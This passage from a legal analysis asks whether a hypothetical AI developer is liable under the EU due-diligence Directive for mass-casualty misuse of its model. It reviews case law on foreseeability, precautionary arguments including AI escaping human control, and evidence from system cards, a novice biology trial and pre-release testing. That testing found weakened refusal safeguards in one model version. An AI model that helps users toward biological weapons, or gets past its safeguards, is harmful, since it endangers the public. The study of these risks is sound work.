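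One objection to the final wording is that even "abuse" sounds like a state's breach of its duties under international law. A company or judge might then look for such a breach before accepting that there is an impact to examine, which could unintentionally raise the threshold. Vogt and Subasinghe (2024), two labour lawyers who are critical of much of the Directive, take the opposite view. In *Protecting Workers' Rights in Global Supply Chains*, they welcomed the change to "abuse" because in international human rights law the term covers the conduct of any actor, while "violation" typically refers to states.

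Their reply is persuasive on who can commit an abuse, and it fits the Committee's use of "abuses" for private actors in General Comment 36. It does not fully resolve the worry about the threshold, since "abuse" could apply to companies and still require more than a harmful effect. Being a private company is therefore no defence for D, but a complainant should expect to have to identify something D did wrong.

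The July 2023 draft of a UN treaty on business and human rights would define abuse more widely, as any act or omission in connection with business activities that results in harm to a person's ability to enjoy a human right. D's failure to repair its safeguards could quite easily fit that definition. *UN Legally Binding Instrument* (2024), a paper European Commission staff wrote to prepare governments for the treaty talks, compares the draft with the Directive. The staff found the two texts' definitions broadly similar and pointed out that the Directive covers impacts that a company causes or jointly causes "through acts or omissions".

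That helps answer the argument that only a positive act can be an abuse. But the treaty is a draft, and the paper does not represent the position of the Commission or the EU. It also links the duties to causing and jointly causing, which draws attention to a part of the Directive that is awkward for the complainant.

### Causing, contributing and being linked

The Guiding Principles distinguish three ways in which a company can be involved in harm. It can cause the harm itself, as when a factory poisons a river. It can contribute to harm by someone else, as when it changes an order so late that the supplier forces its staff to work through the night. Or, without doing either, it can be directly linked to the harm through its products, services or business relationships, as when a supplier secretly passes work to a workshop that employs children. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Directive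 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the compromise text that EU governments endorsed that March, restates all three in a recital.

Under the Guiding Principles, a company that causes or contributes to harm should stop and help to remedy the damage. If it is only linked to the harm, it should use whatever influence it has on the business responsible, but it does not have to pay for a remedy itself.

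D did not cause an attack in this sense, but it may well have contributed to one. Ruggie wrote in 2017 that contributing to a harm and being linked to it lie on a continuum. Where a company falls depends on how far it enabled or encouraged the harm, whether it knew or should have known about it, and how good its preventive steps were. D's model gave meaningful help, D's tests had shown the risk, and its safeguards sometimes failed. But D had not encouraged anyone, and it had tried to prevent misuse. On balance, D seems better described as contributing to the harm, though a company with the same model and much stronger safeguards might only be linked to it.

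The Directive uses different terms. When a company chooses preventive measures under Article 10, it must consider whether the impact may be "caused only by the company", caused jointly with a subsidiary or business partner, or caused only by a business partner in its chain of activities. The legislators explained in a recital that joint causation doesn't require equal shares. It includes cases in which the company substantially facilitates or encourages harm by a partner, but excludes minor or trivial contributions, so "jointly caused" is closer to "contributed" than it first appears.

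It still requires a subsidiary or a business partner. D's user is an individual planning murder, and the three possibilities do not include an impact that D and a stranger cause together. D's lawyers would conclude that the legislators never meant to cover such an impact. The complainant could reply that Article 10 lists these possibilities only to help a company choose its measures, and that neither the definition of an impact nor the duty to identify impacts repeats them. Or the complainant could argue that D alone caused the risk, which the user then turned into deaths, by releasing a model whose safeguards it knew to be unreliable.

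The text better supports the first reply, because a list of factors to take into "due account" is a poor place for a limit on the whole law. But the gap exists, and a cautious judge could rely on it. Commission staff summarised the Directive as covering impacts that the company causes or jointly causes.

### Weapons and surveillance systems

Other industries have faced the question of what a seller owes to people its customers harm. In 2022 the UN's working group on business and human rights, a panel of independent experts, published guidance on the arms industry. Under the Guiding Principles, an arms company has to carry out its own human rights due diligence, including on what its customers may do with its products. Arms companies tend to argue that the government licensing an export has already judged the risk, but the working group did not accept this as a substitute for the company's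 own work.

If that holds for a company with a government licence, it should also hold for D, whose customers no government has checked. The comparison has limits, since weapons are made to kill or injure, while D's model is mostly useful for harmless work. An arms maker also tends to know its buyers, many of which are governments with a public record. But the guidance shows that, under the Guiding Principles, harm done by a buyer can still be the seller's concern.

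The EU legislators were less demanding. Once a government has authorised the export of weapons or other export-controlled products, their distribution, transport and storage are excluded from the chain of activities. The Council of the EU explained in recital 25 that a separate regulation covers "dual-use" items, which are civilian goods that also have military or similar uses, including some surveillance software. Under that regulation, governments should consider whether buyers may use such goods for internal repression or serious human rights violations.

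The Directive's exclusion applies only to what business partners do with a product after a government has approved its export, and leaves the company's own operations covered. D's lawyers could argue that a law that lets a missile manufacturer ignore its distributors can hardly make an AI developer answer for its users, but there is little reason to extend the exclusion to a product that no authority has reviewed. Still, the exclusion makes the UN's arms guidance a weaker precedent under the Directive than under the Guiding Principles.

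The French company Amesys sold a system for monitoring internet traffic to Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya. In 2011, two human rights organisations filed a criminal complaint in Paris alleging that Libyan officials had used the system to track down opponents and then tortured them. Ten years later, investigating judges placed former executives under formal investigation for complicity in torture. A formal investigation can lead to a trial, but it is not a finding of guilt.

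Amesys is accused of complicity in torture, not of torturing anyone itself. French criminal law treats a person who knowingly helps another to commit a crime as an accomplice, so the help is itself a wrong even though the torturer chose freely to act. The commentary to the Guiding Principles describes a similar test in international criminal law, under which the helper must knowingly give practical assistance that has a substantial effect on the crime. These rules weaken the claim that someone else's crime always breaks the link between seller and victim.

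The Amesys case is only a partial guide to D's. Amesys had one identified customer, a dictatorship with a long record of abuse, and its product was built for surveillance. D knew that some user might one day plan a massacre, but did not know which one. That general awareness would probably not make D an accomplice to murder.

The Directive doesn't require complicity, though. It requires companies to look for risks and take appropriate measures, and that duty would be of little use if it applied only once a company was criminally guilty. Amesys is evidence that a supplier can commit a wrong of its own through a customer's crime, but it is weaker evidence of how much knowledge the Directive requires.

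### How far EU courts would rely on General Comment 36

The broad reading relies heavily on General Comment 36. The International Court of Justice would give the comment "great weight", but EU courts do not have to follow that court. A dispute about D would begin before a national authority or judge, who could ask the EU's Court of Justice what the right-to-life entry means. The answer would bind courts in every member state.

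The main decision on D's side would be the European Court of Justice's *Grant v South-West Trains Ltd (Case C-249/96)* (1998). A British train company gave cheap travel to its employees' partners of the opposite sex but refused it to Lisa Grant's female partner. Grant claimed this was sex discrimination under the EU rules on equal pay. She relied on the Human Rights Committee, which had said when deciding a complaint against Australia that "sex" in the Covenant includes sexual orientation.

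The Luxembourg judges accepted that they take the Covenant into account, but pointed out that the Committee is not a court and that its findings are not legally binding. They added that the Committee had given no specific reasons for its view, which did not seem to reflect the generally accepted meaning of sex discrimination at the time. Grant lost because the judges refused to widen the equal pay rules on the basis of the Committee's view.

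D's case differs from Grant's because the right-to-life entry expressly requires an interpretation in line with Article 6(1) of the Covenant, while the equal pay article did not mention the Covenant at all. Grant was therefore relying on the Committee to broaden an EU rule that had its own history. In *Grant* the Court determined the scope of the equal pay article from its wording, purpose and legal context, and the same method would lead it directly to the Covenant here. General Comment 36 is also much fuller than the brief remark on which Grant relied, and gives reasons and supporting authorities for many of its paragraphs.

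The Court has since become more willing to cite UN committees. In *M.A. v État belge*, a 2021 case about ordering a child's father to leave Belgium, it cited a general comment by the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child to confirm that the child's interests mattered, a conclusion it could also draw from EU law and the children's rights treaty. The Court might well treat General Comment 36 the same way.

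D's lawyers can also argue from the drafting of the Annex. The group that included Amnesty International noted that the Directive did not refer to general comments on economic and social rights, and asked for non-binding instruments to be listed. The legislators listed only treaties, all of which the member states have ratified. European Commission staff called the result a "closed catalogue". The lawyers can therefore argue that a complainant who relies on General Comment 36 is using the kind of text that the legislators decided to leave out.

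The argument goes too far, because the catalogue limits which rights and treaties count, and the complainant is not adding to either. Article 6(1) is very short and has to be interpreted, and it would be perverse for a judge to ignore the body that states set up to supervise the treaty. But the argument is still a fair reason not to treat the comment as part of the Directive. Where the Committee went well beyond settled law, as it did on autonomous weapons, an EU court has good reason to be cautious about following it.

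The Court might not need the comment to find that the right to life includes protection against private killers. Article 2 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects life, and the Court must give it at least the meaning that the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg gives the equivalent right in the European Convention on Human Rights. The Strasbourg case law includes a duty to protect people from private killers. It has no obvious equivalent to the comment's paragraph 66, on weapons of mass destruction, so a complainant who wants to use that paragraph's stronger language would have to persuade the judges to follow the Committee itself.

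National courts are less predictable. *Giving due consideration*, a chapter on how they use UN findings, describes a judicial "duty to consider" those findings that appears only occasionally in judgments. Practice varies between states, courts and even individual judges, some of whom may not know the findings exist. Until the Court of Justice rules, D's chances could depend on which country's authority supervises it.

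### Developer D under both readings

On the narrow reading, only D's user abuses the right to life. D would still have to examine its own security guards and conditions at its suppliers, but it could leave mass-casualty misuse out of its human rights due diligence, even with the test results on file. The second limb of the definition does not change this, because it covers only rights that are missing from the list.

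The greatest weakness of the narrow reading is that the result would be the same even if D had removed every safeguard to attract more customers. The legislators treated a company's failure to control its guards as an abuse even when a single person dies. It is hard to believe that they would have excluded deliberate indifference to thousands of deaths merely because the killer was a customer.

On the broad reading, D's own conduct is the abuse. It released a model that it knew could help an amateur make progress towards a biological weapon, and it kept selling access while its safeguards sometimes failed. The deaths that might follow are a potential adverse impact, which D has to identify and assess before any attack takes place. D may still have complied with the law if it has taken all the measures the Directive requires.

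The broad reading is more convincing on these facts, provided it is limited to what D itself decides and controls. D's tests show that the model gives significant help with a biological weapon, and D can change the model, its filters and its terms of access. This reading would not make D responsible for every murder in which its model played some part. For example, a user who asks for directions to the victim's house gets only what a map would provide, and D's tests revealed no special danger of that kind.

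If D published the model for anyone to download, it would lose most of that control. The comparison with badly supervised guards would fit less well, because D could no longer supervise anything. A complainant would have to focus on D's own decision to publish. It would make little sense for D to escape the duty by giving up control of a model it knew to be dangerous.

Suppose D sells through the cloud company, which switches off one of D's filters to make the service faster, and D knows but does nothing. The attacker is still a stranger, but D and the cloud company have created the danger together, the cloud company by an act and D by an omission. If the cloud company counts as a business partner in D's chain of activities, the Directive's words on joint causation fit this case better than they fit a direct sale to the attacker.

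## Applying the legal test of foreseeability

Even if D can abuse the right to life by selling access to a model with unreliable safeguards, the law does not require it to prevent dangers that nobody could have foreseen. D will argue that it could not have known this user would plan an attack, and a complainant will reply that D knew some user might. The outcome depends on how much a company has to know before a risk counts as foreseeable, and courts have given several answers.

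### Where foreseeability enters the Directive

The Directive's express foreseeability condition does not apply to the right to life. The condition appears only in the second limb of the definition of an adverse human rights impact, and the right to life falls under the first because the Annex lists it. A court would normally assume that the legislators left the condition out of the first limb deliberately, since they included it in the second, though D's lawyers might argue that it is implicit in both.

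This gives a complainant only limited help, because foreseeability still matters for the right to life. For an unlisted right, a complainant has to prove foreseeability before the harm counts as an impact at all. For the right to life, the issue comes up later, when an authority or court asks whether D met its obligations. Article 10(1) requires a company to take appropriate measures against potential impacts that "have been, or should have been, identified". A company therefore cannot avoid this duty by not looking, but the duty does not cover an impact that it looked for properly and did not find.

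The European Parliament and Council made that job easier in 2026 by amending Article 8. A company now starts with a "scoping exercise", based "solely on reasonably available information", to find the general areas where harm is most likely and most severe. It then examines those areas in depth. D's test results are in its own files, so they are available. A competitor that had never tested its model for dangerous biology could say that it had no information about the risk, unless published research on similar models had already given it reason to worry.

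Foreseeability also matters under Article 6 of the Covenant, because the Human Rights Committee limits the duty to protect life to "reasonably foreseeable" threats. EU judges would probably also look at the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, which sets the minimum for the EU Charter's right to life. These cases all concern governments, so a lawyer has to adapt them before using them for or against D.

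### Threats to a particular person and to the public

The strictest test comes from *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998). In 1987 a London school told the police about a teacher, Paget-Lewis, who had become obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman. The police and the school met five times that spring. Over the following months someone vandalised the Osmans' home, and Paget-Lewis allegedly told education officials that he might "do a sort of Hungerford", a reference to a recent mass shooting. In March 1988 he shot Ahmet's father dead and seriously wounded Ahmet.

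The European Court of Human Rights held that a state breaches its duty if the authorities knew, or should have known, that someone's crimes posed a "real and immediate risk" to the life of one or more identified people, and did not take reasonable steps to avoid it. The judges rejected the British government's argument that only gross negligence or wilful disregard would breach the duty. But the family lost, because the judges could not find a moment at which the police should have known that the Osmans' lives were in danger. A psychiatrist had seen Paget-Lewis three times and found no mental illness, no evidence connected him to the vandalism, and his threat seemed more likely to be aimed at the deputy headmaster.

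The English judge Lord Phillips later described the *Osman* standard as "a very high degree of risk" (quoted in Deka Chambers' *Failure to remove claims*, 2022). The Strasbourg judges were strict because human conduct is unpredictable, the police have limited resources, and suspects have rights too. The first reason applies to D's users as much as to Paget-Lewis. The other two are weaker in D's case, because D can repair a filter without searching anyone's home or knowing whom the filter will stop.

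In *Mastromatteo v Italy* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights dropped the requirement of an identified victim. In November 1989 four criminals robbed a bank, and one of them then killed a passer-by. The killer was on leave from a prison sentence of more than fifteen years for attempted murder, armed robbery and other offences, and one of his accomplices was a prisoner in a semi-custodial programme. The Court accepted that Italy owed "general protection to society" against such prisoners, and that the relevant risk was to the public at large.

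Italy still won because it had no warning that releasing these two men would put lives at real and immediate risk. The judges who released them had favourable reports from the prison authorities, and few prisoners in such programmes committed crimes. Without a warning, the state was not responsible for the death, even though the victim would have lived if the men had stayed in prison.

*Risk reduction or redemption*, a study of offenders' rehabilitation, describes the principle in *Mastromatteo* as a duty to protect unidentified members of the public from convicted offenders. That wording shows how narrow the case is. Italy held the killers in custody and decided to release them, whereas D has no custody of its users. D does control its model, and the reports it had when it decided to release the model were unfavourable. However, those reports concerned the product, not the person who would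 misuse it.

### Dangerous activities

The Strasbourg court has been more demanding when the danger comes from an activity. Thirty-nine people died in April 1993 when methane exploded at a rubbish tip beside an Istanbul slum, according to e-lawresources' *Oneryildiz v Turkey*. Nearly two years earlier, experts appointed by a local court had reported that the tip had no means of preventing such an explosion. The councils responsible had tried to have the report set aside.

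In *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had violated the right to life, and called it "a decisive factor" that practical information about the threat had been available. Turkey had argued that it had no duty to act without an immediate danger. The Court kept the language of "real and immediate" risk, but evidently considered a danger that had existed for years immediate enough. It also held that the duty to protect life applies to "any activity, whether public or not", and all the more to industrial activities that are dangerous by nature. States need rules on the licensing, operation, security and supervision of these industrial activities.

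D could argue that running an AI model is not a dangerous activity, because the judgment mentions waste sites, a fertiliser factory and nuclear tests, while most of what D's customers do with its model is as harmless as writing software. D's better argument is that methane can explode without anyone wanting it to, while its model can't start an epidemic unless somebody decides to. But D's test results are very like the experts' report. Both identified a specific defect before any disaster and reached people who had the power to fix it.

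Criminals caused much of the danger in *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in January 2025, so the case answers part of D's argument. According to Sommardal's *A Landmark Judgment* (2025), criminal groups, businesses and individuals had illegally dumped, buried and burned hazardous waste for decades around Naples and Caserta, in an area of about 2.9 million people. The authorities had known about the dumping since at least the early 1990s. In 1996 a parliamentary inquiry noted rising cancer rates, and studies in 2004 and 2005 found more cancer in the areas with illegal tips but did not prove that the waste caused it.

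The judges did not require a proven scientific link between the pollution and any applicant's illness, although Italy's main defence was that nobody had shown one. They defined a "real" risk as a serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable threat to life, and an "imminent" one as close in place and time. The pollution met both definitions for people who had lived for years in the affected towns. Italy still had to protect them despite uncertainty about the pollution's exact effects, because the duty to protect includes investigating how serious the risk is. Otherwise a government could delay its investigation and then use its own ignorance as a defence.

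Italy lost, and the judges gave it two years from the date the judgment became final to carry out detailed reforms. A developer that avoided testing its model for fear of the results would be in much the same position as Italy. The comparison is weaker in another respect, because the dumping had gone on for decades and was still going on when the applicants complained, so nobody had to predict whether criminals would do it.

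### Foreseeability before the Human Rights Committee

The Human Rights Committee has applied General Comment 36 to three cases about the environment. In *Portillo Cáceres v Paraguay* (2019), soy producers sprayed large quantities of pesticide next to the homes of farming families. A 26-year-old farmer died in 2011, and many of his neighbours were poisoned. That year, a Paraguayan court found that the authorities had failed in their duties, but the spraying continued. The Committee held that the threat to the families' lives was reasonably foreseeable and that Paraguay had violated Article 6.

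This case shows that a state can violate Article 6 by failing to control private businesses. It gives little guidance on how much warning is enough, because a man had died and a court had already ruled against the authorities.

In *Teitiota v New Zealand*, decided a few months later, a man from Kiribati argued that New Zealand had endangered his life by sending him home. The rising sea had contaminated fresh water on his island and left so little habitable land that disputes over it had turned violent. The Committee would overrule New Zealand's assessment only if it was clearly arbitrary, manifestly wrong or a denial of justice, and concluded that he had not sufficiently shown a real risk to his life. Because this was a deportation case, he had to show a danger to himself, whereas a complainant against D would be concerned with a danger to everyone.

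In *Billy v Australia* (2022), a group of Torres Strait Islanders complained that Australia was doing too little to protect their low-lying islands from climate change. They won on their rights to family life and culture but lost on Article 6. The majority was not persuaded that they faced a real and reasonably foreseeable risk of physical danger or extreme hardship that could threaten their lives. The islanders expected their islands to become uninhabitable in 10 to 15 years, but the majority thought this left Australia time to protect or move them, and it was already building sea walls. Some members dissented, partly because the majority had borrowed its test from deportation cases.

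D's lawyers could use *Billy* to argue that there is still time to improve the safeguards, and that D is working on them. But sea levels rise slowly enough for people to measure the change and respond, while D might learn of an attack only after it had happened. The danger also already exists if D is selling access while its safeguards fail.

### A threat without a known victim, attacker or precedent

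Mass-casualty misuse lacks most of what made the danger obvious in the cases that complainants won. Nobody knows who the victims will be, which would defeat a claim under *Osman*. But *Osman* concerned police protection for particular people, and the later Strasbourg cases do not require a named target. In *Öneryıldız* and *Cannavacciuolo*, living near the danger was enough. An engineered disease would not be confined to one area, so a complainant would have to combine those cases with *Mastromatteo*, where the whole public was at risk.

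The attacker is also unknown. In *Osman* and *Mastromatteo* the authorities had particular men to assess, and they were not held responsible because what they knew about those men was not alarming enough. D knows nothing alarming about its user either. *Cannavacciuolo* helps the complainant more, because Italy's duty did not depend on knowing which criminals would dump the next load. Italy knew what kind of crime to expect and roughly where.

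Low probability is harder to deal with, because the judges in these cases did not set a numerical threshold for a "real" risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that D's model adds a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an attack that kills 100,000 people in the EU. That averages 100 deaths a year, more than twice the number killed in the methane explosion. But the EU has about 450 million inhabitants, so the yearly risk to any one of them is about one in 4.5 million. A court would dismiss the danger as remote if it considered the risk to each person, but might call it intolerable if it considered the risk to the public as a whole.

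The Directive's wording could support both views. D must examine in depth the areas where harm is "most likely to occur and most severe", and its lawyers could argue that an unlikely catastrophe meets only the severity condition. The complainant would answer that a company has to weigh likelihood and severity together, because otherwise it could ignore any disaster that was rare enough, including the collapse of a dam.

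The lack of a past attack is the easiest of these gaps to address. The experts in Istanbul gave their warning before the explosion, and that warning was what counted against Turkey. The Committee accepts that a state can breach Article 6 even if nobody dies, and the Directive covers potential impacts. But in every case that complainants won, the judges were looking back at deaths or years of exposure to poison. An authority that investigated D before any attack would be asking a court to find a danger foreseeable without hindsight.

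### The precautionary argument

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that governments must act against the danger that AI will wipe out humanity, especially by escaping human control, even when nobody can say how likely this is. The argument begins with the precautionary principle, which developed mainly in environmental law. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

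Druzin and colleagues regard precaution as a general principle of international law that can require states to act. An international tribunal on the law of the sea, for example, held that states must take precautions against damage by the seabed contractors they sponsor once there are "plausible indications of potential risks". The EU's Court of Justice similarly expected public authorities to respond once they had serious scientific information about the possible health risks of electronic cigarettes, a relatively new product.

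They next argue from the right to life. The ban on arbitrary killing doesn't cover private AI companies, so they rely on the state's duty to protect life, which applies whatever the source of the threat, including natural disasters.

Druzin and colleagues then argue that the threat need be neither certain nor imminent. They treat *Osman* as a restrictive approach that belongs to policing. They counter it with General Comment 36, the Strasbourg cases on dangerous activities, and a 2017 opinion in which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights applied precaution to the right to life. They also quote Yuval Shany, the comment's rapporteur, who told the Committee that a state ignoring the causes of a threat is "closing the stable door after the horse has bolted". They conclude that states must keep assessing the risks of AI and must regulate its development.

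This last step is the weakest. The paragraph on precaution in General Comment 36 and the Inter-American opinion are both about the environment. Druzin and colleagues extend them to AI by arguing that the right to life has to be effective in practice. They cite *Billy* to show that the Committee will consider threats 10 to 15 years away. It did, but that time frame was one of the reasons the islanders lost. The rubbish tip case doesn't help much either, because the danger of methane was not scientifically uncertain. *Cannavacciuolo* supports their argument better, since the judges relied on "a precautionary approach" where the science was incomplete, although they stressed that the general risk had been known for a long time.

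Lawyers also disagree about whether the precautionary principle is binding. On a weaker reading, it permits a state to restrict a product before the evidence is complete, which helps the state when a company challenges the restriction, but does not oblige it to do so. Critics of AI regulation add that its burdens are certain, while the danger is speculative. Druzin and colleagues reply that even Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of the principle, accepts it for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. That is a good answer for extinction, but it leaves open what a regulator should do when caution itself causes deaths, for instance by delaying a model that would help to develop medicines.

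Druzin and colleagues also want AI developers to prove that their products are safe before selling them, because they have most of the information. They acknowledge that this reversal of the burden of proof does not yet have enough international support. In 2010, in a dispute over pulp mills on the River Uruguay, the International Court of Justice said that a precautionary approach might be relevant to interpreting a treaty but did not reverse the burden of proof.

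Applying the argument to D requires extending it from states to companies and finding a basis for precaution in the Directive. Druzin and colleagues accept that international human rights law does not yet oblige private companies to take precautions against AI risks, so the obligation would have to come from the Directive. The right-to-life entry refers to Article 6(1) and does not mention precaution. The legislators also included their own rule for uncertain risks, which requires measures to match the severity and likelihood of the harm. A judge could use precaution to help decide what a company "should have" identified, but would have trouble turning it into a separate duty.

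The other step, from extinction to misuse, makes the argument easier in one respect. Experts disagree about whether AI could escape human control, but nobody doubts that a person with a biological weapon can kill. D can test how much its model helps such a person, so it has less need of a principle designed for scientific ignorance. It remains uncertain whether a capable person will try, but precaution fits that question poorly because more research into the model won't answer it. Most cases of misuse also have lower stakes than extinction, which weakens the argument because much of its force comes from the size of the stakes.

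### What Developer D should have foreseen

The tests give different answers on the same facts.

| Test | Was the risk foreseeable to D? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| *Osman* | No | D had no sign that anyone in particular was in danger |
| *Mastromatteo* | Probably not | The public counts, but D had no warning about this user |
| *Öneryıldız* | Yes, if running the model is a dangerous activity | D's tests had revealed the defect |
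| *Cannavacciuolo* | Probably | The threat is serious and D could investigate it, though no similar crime was under way |
| Human Rights Committee | Probably | D knew of the danger, but *Billy* lets it argue that it had time to act |
| Precaution | Yes | Plausible signs of grave harm are enough |

Most of the disagreement is about what D has to foresee. Under *Osman* and *Mastromatteo* it is the conduct of a dangerous person, and under *Öneryıldız* it is the failure of a dangerous thing. The second approach suits the Directive better because a company carrying out due diligence examines its operations and products for possible harm, and it would rarely find any if it had to name the wrongdoer first. *Osman* was a test for when police officers must intervene to protect someone, which D is not being asked to do.

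On that approach, a complainant may not need to rely on the words "should have been", because D had already identified the danger in its tests. D's lawyers would reply that it had identified a capability, which becomes an impact on people only if someone uses it to kill. That is true, but D built safeguards against exactly this use, and it would find it awkward to explain why it had spent money on preventing something it could not foresee.

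*Öneryıldız* would be much less useful to a complainant if D's tests had been inconclusive, with some testers finding that the model gave meaningful help and others finding that it gave none. The complainant would then have to rely on precaution or on the duty to investigate in *Cannavacciuolo*. D could be at fault for not running better tests, even though it did not yet know that the model was dangerous.

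Suppose instead that D's monitoring system flags a user who asks how to release a pathogen in a particular railway station next week, and nobody at D reads the alert. D now has a suspect, a place and a date. The possible victims are still strangers, but they are a far more definite group than the general public, and a court might find that even the *Osman* test was met. D would have to deal with that user at once, as well as improve its filters in general.

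Foreseeability also depends on the kind of attack. D tested whether its model could help with biological weapons. If the user instead shuts down a city's water supply by hacking its computers, those results are weak evidence that D could have foreseen the attack, because a model that is good at biology may be poor at breaking into computer systems. The complainant would have to show that D should have tested for cyberattacks as well.

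## Gathering evidence that mass-casualty misuse is foreseeable

D's own test results are the best evidence against it, but an outsider may never see them. A complainant would probably have to start with public evidence about comparable models, much of it from their developers. Most of this public evidence dates from 2025 and 2026. Newer evidence will have replaced it by July 2029, when the national rules start to apply, but the older evidence would still help show how long AI developers had known about the danger.

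### What developers publish about their own models

When a large AI developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on how it tested the model and what it found. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares its results with thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, does the same with its Preparedness Framework. The companies wrote these policies themselves to plan how they would respond as their models became more dangerous.

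Anthropic and OpenAI both strengthened their biological safeguards in 2025. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with more protection because it could not rule out that the model would give would-be weapon makers the level of help at which its policy called for it, according to its *System card* (2025). OpenAI took a similar step in July with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code for its user. OpenAI wrote in the *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it had "decided to treat" the launch as High capability in biology and chemistry.

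D's lawyers would stress this wording. They would argue that a company that can't rule out a risk, or that decides to treat a model as dangerous, may simply be acting cautiously on weak evidence, and that a court that treated this caution as an admission would be punishing the company for being careful.

Anthropic's later findings are firmer. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, Anthropic judged that the model could "meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon", a level it calls CB-1. It had placed the previous version at the same level in June, in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5. Anthropic judged that neither model reached the next level, CB-2, at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new kind of weapon, though it held this view of Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

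The CB-1 finding is very close to what D's tests showed. It would help a complainant a great deal, because a company has little commercial reason to write that its product could help someone make a weapon, although such a warning also advertises the model's capabilities.

The finding proves less about what an ordinary customer can get. Anthropic sells the same model in two forms. Only vetted people and organisations can use Mythos directly, while Fable, the version for everyone else, has extra safeguards. Anthropic explained that these are aimed at people who might use the model to help develop biological weapons or compromise critical public infrastructure. It added in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that it can offer Fable to all users because of the safeguards. Like D, Anthropic would struggle to call a use unforeseeable after building safeguards against it.

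OpenAI's ratings are further evidence that mass-casualty misuse is foreseeable. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the company rated GPT-6.2 Astra, its latest flagship model, High for biological and chemical capabilities. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes separate tests for Critical, the next level up.

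Some findings would help the defence. In June 2026 Anthropic judged, again with some uncertainty, that Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, would give limited help to people who couldn't otherwise make such weapons. A complainant therefore can't apply a finding about the strongest models to every developer, and has to use findings about models roughly as capable as D's.

The thresholds also involve a good deal of judgment. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that its November model had not reached CB-2, but called such assessments "a function of vibes" and asked what result would have crossed the line. MCNAIR, reviewing the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, pointed out that the CB-2 decision depends heavily on labor-intensive tests. Anthropic also updated its threshold for new weapons that summer, as the contents list of its *Risk Report*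 (2026) shows, so anyone comparing system cards over time has to check which definition each one used. These doubts mostly concern CB-2, but a complainant against D needs only something like CB-1, because D's user is an amateur who could do enough harm with an existing weapon.

### Trials with novices

A model that scores well on a written test may still be of little use to a beginner in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, using what they describe as the largest public randomised trial of its kind. Most earlier studies looked at planning on paper, and the few with hands-on work were short or had at most ten participants.

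The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

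Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. The data are roughly consistent with the AI group being anywhere from a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely to finish as the internet group (the 95% confidence interval). With only nine successes in all, the trial could have missed a large benefit from AI.

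The partial results favour the AI group. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have had no effect or even slightly reduced the chance of success.

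D's lawyers would call this the best experiment available and point out that models without filters made no detectable difference to who finished. The complainant would answer that failing to detect a difference does not show there is none, and that the legal test is risk, not statistical significance. The models' age also weakens the defence, since they date from mid-2025 and developers had released several stronger generations by the end of 2026. A trial of D's own model, or of one equally capable, would be much better evidence for either side.

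A complainant could also cite the five people who succeeded with only the internet as evidence that a few beginners can get through difficult laboratory work in eight weeks, so even modest extra help could matter if enough people tried. D could use the same result to argue that those five didn't need a model.

Anthropic has run a different kind of exercise, on harder research problems and with some specialists among the participants. Mowshowitz quotes the results for Mythos 5.2 in two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. In the first, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in the 16 hours available without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the second. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. But no report had yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and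 the model tended to overestimate how new its ideas were. These time savings are people's estimates, so they are weaker evidence than a comparison between randomly assigned groups. They are also of little use for judging how much the model would help amateurs like D's user.

### Outside assessments and professional guidance

A developer assesses its own model in a system card, so a court would probably give more weight to an outside tester's findings. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one outside assessment. OpenAI gave SecureBio access to the model about three weeks before release and suggested ways to get the best performance from it, but SecureBio chose its own methods.

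The model scored about 61% on a difficult test of virology knowledge, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. SecureBio did not find a sudden jump in ability, since some scores rose and others fell compared with earlier models. It excluded questions the model refused to answer, so the 61% measures what the model knows, and a customer facing the full safeguards would get less help from it.

SecureBio also found a weakness in the safeguards. An early version of the model with one layer of protection switched off refused only about 2% of a set of high-risk requests, while earlier models had refused them all under similar conditions. OpenAI then supplied a corrected version that refused every request, as the versions with full safeguards had done throughout.

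A complainant could use this episode as evidence that protection can weaken from one model to the next, so a developer cannot rely on tests of earlier models. It would do OpenAI little harm, because the company let an outsider look for the problem and fixed it before release, whereas D went on selling access.

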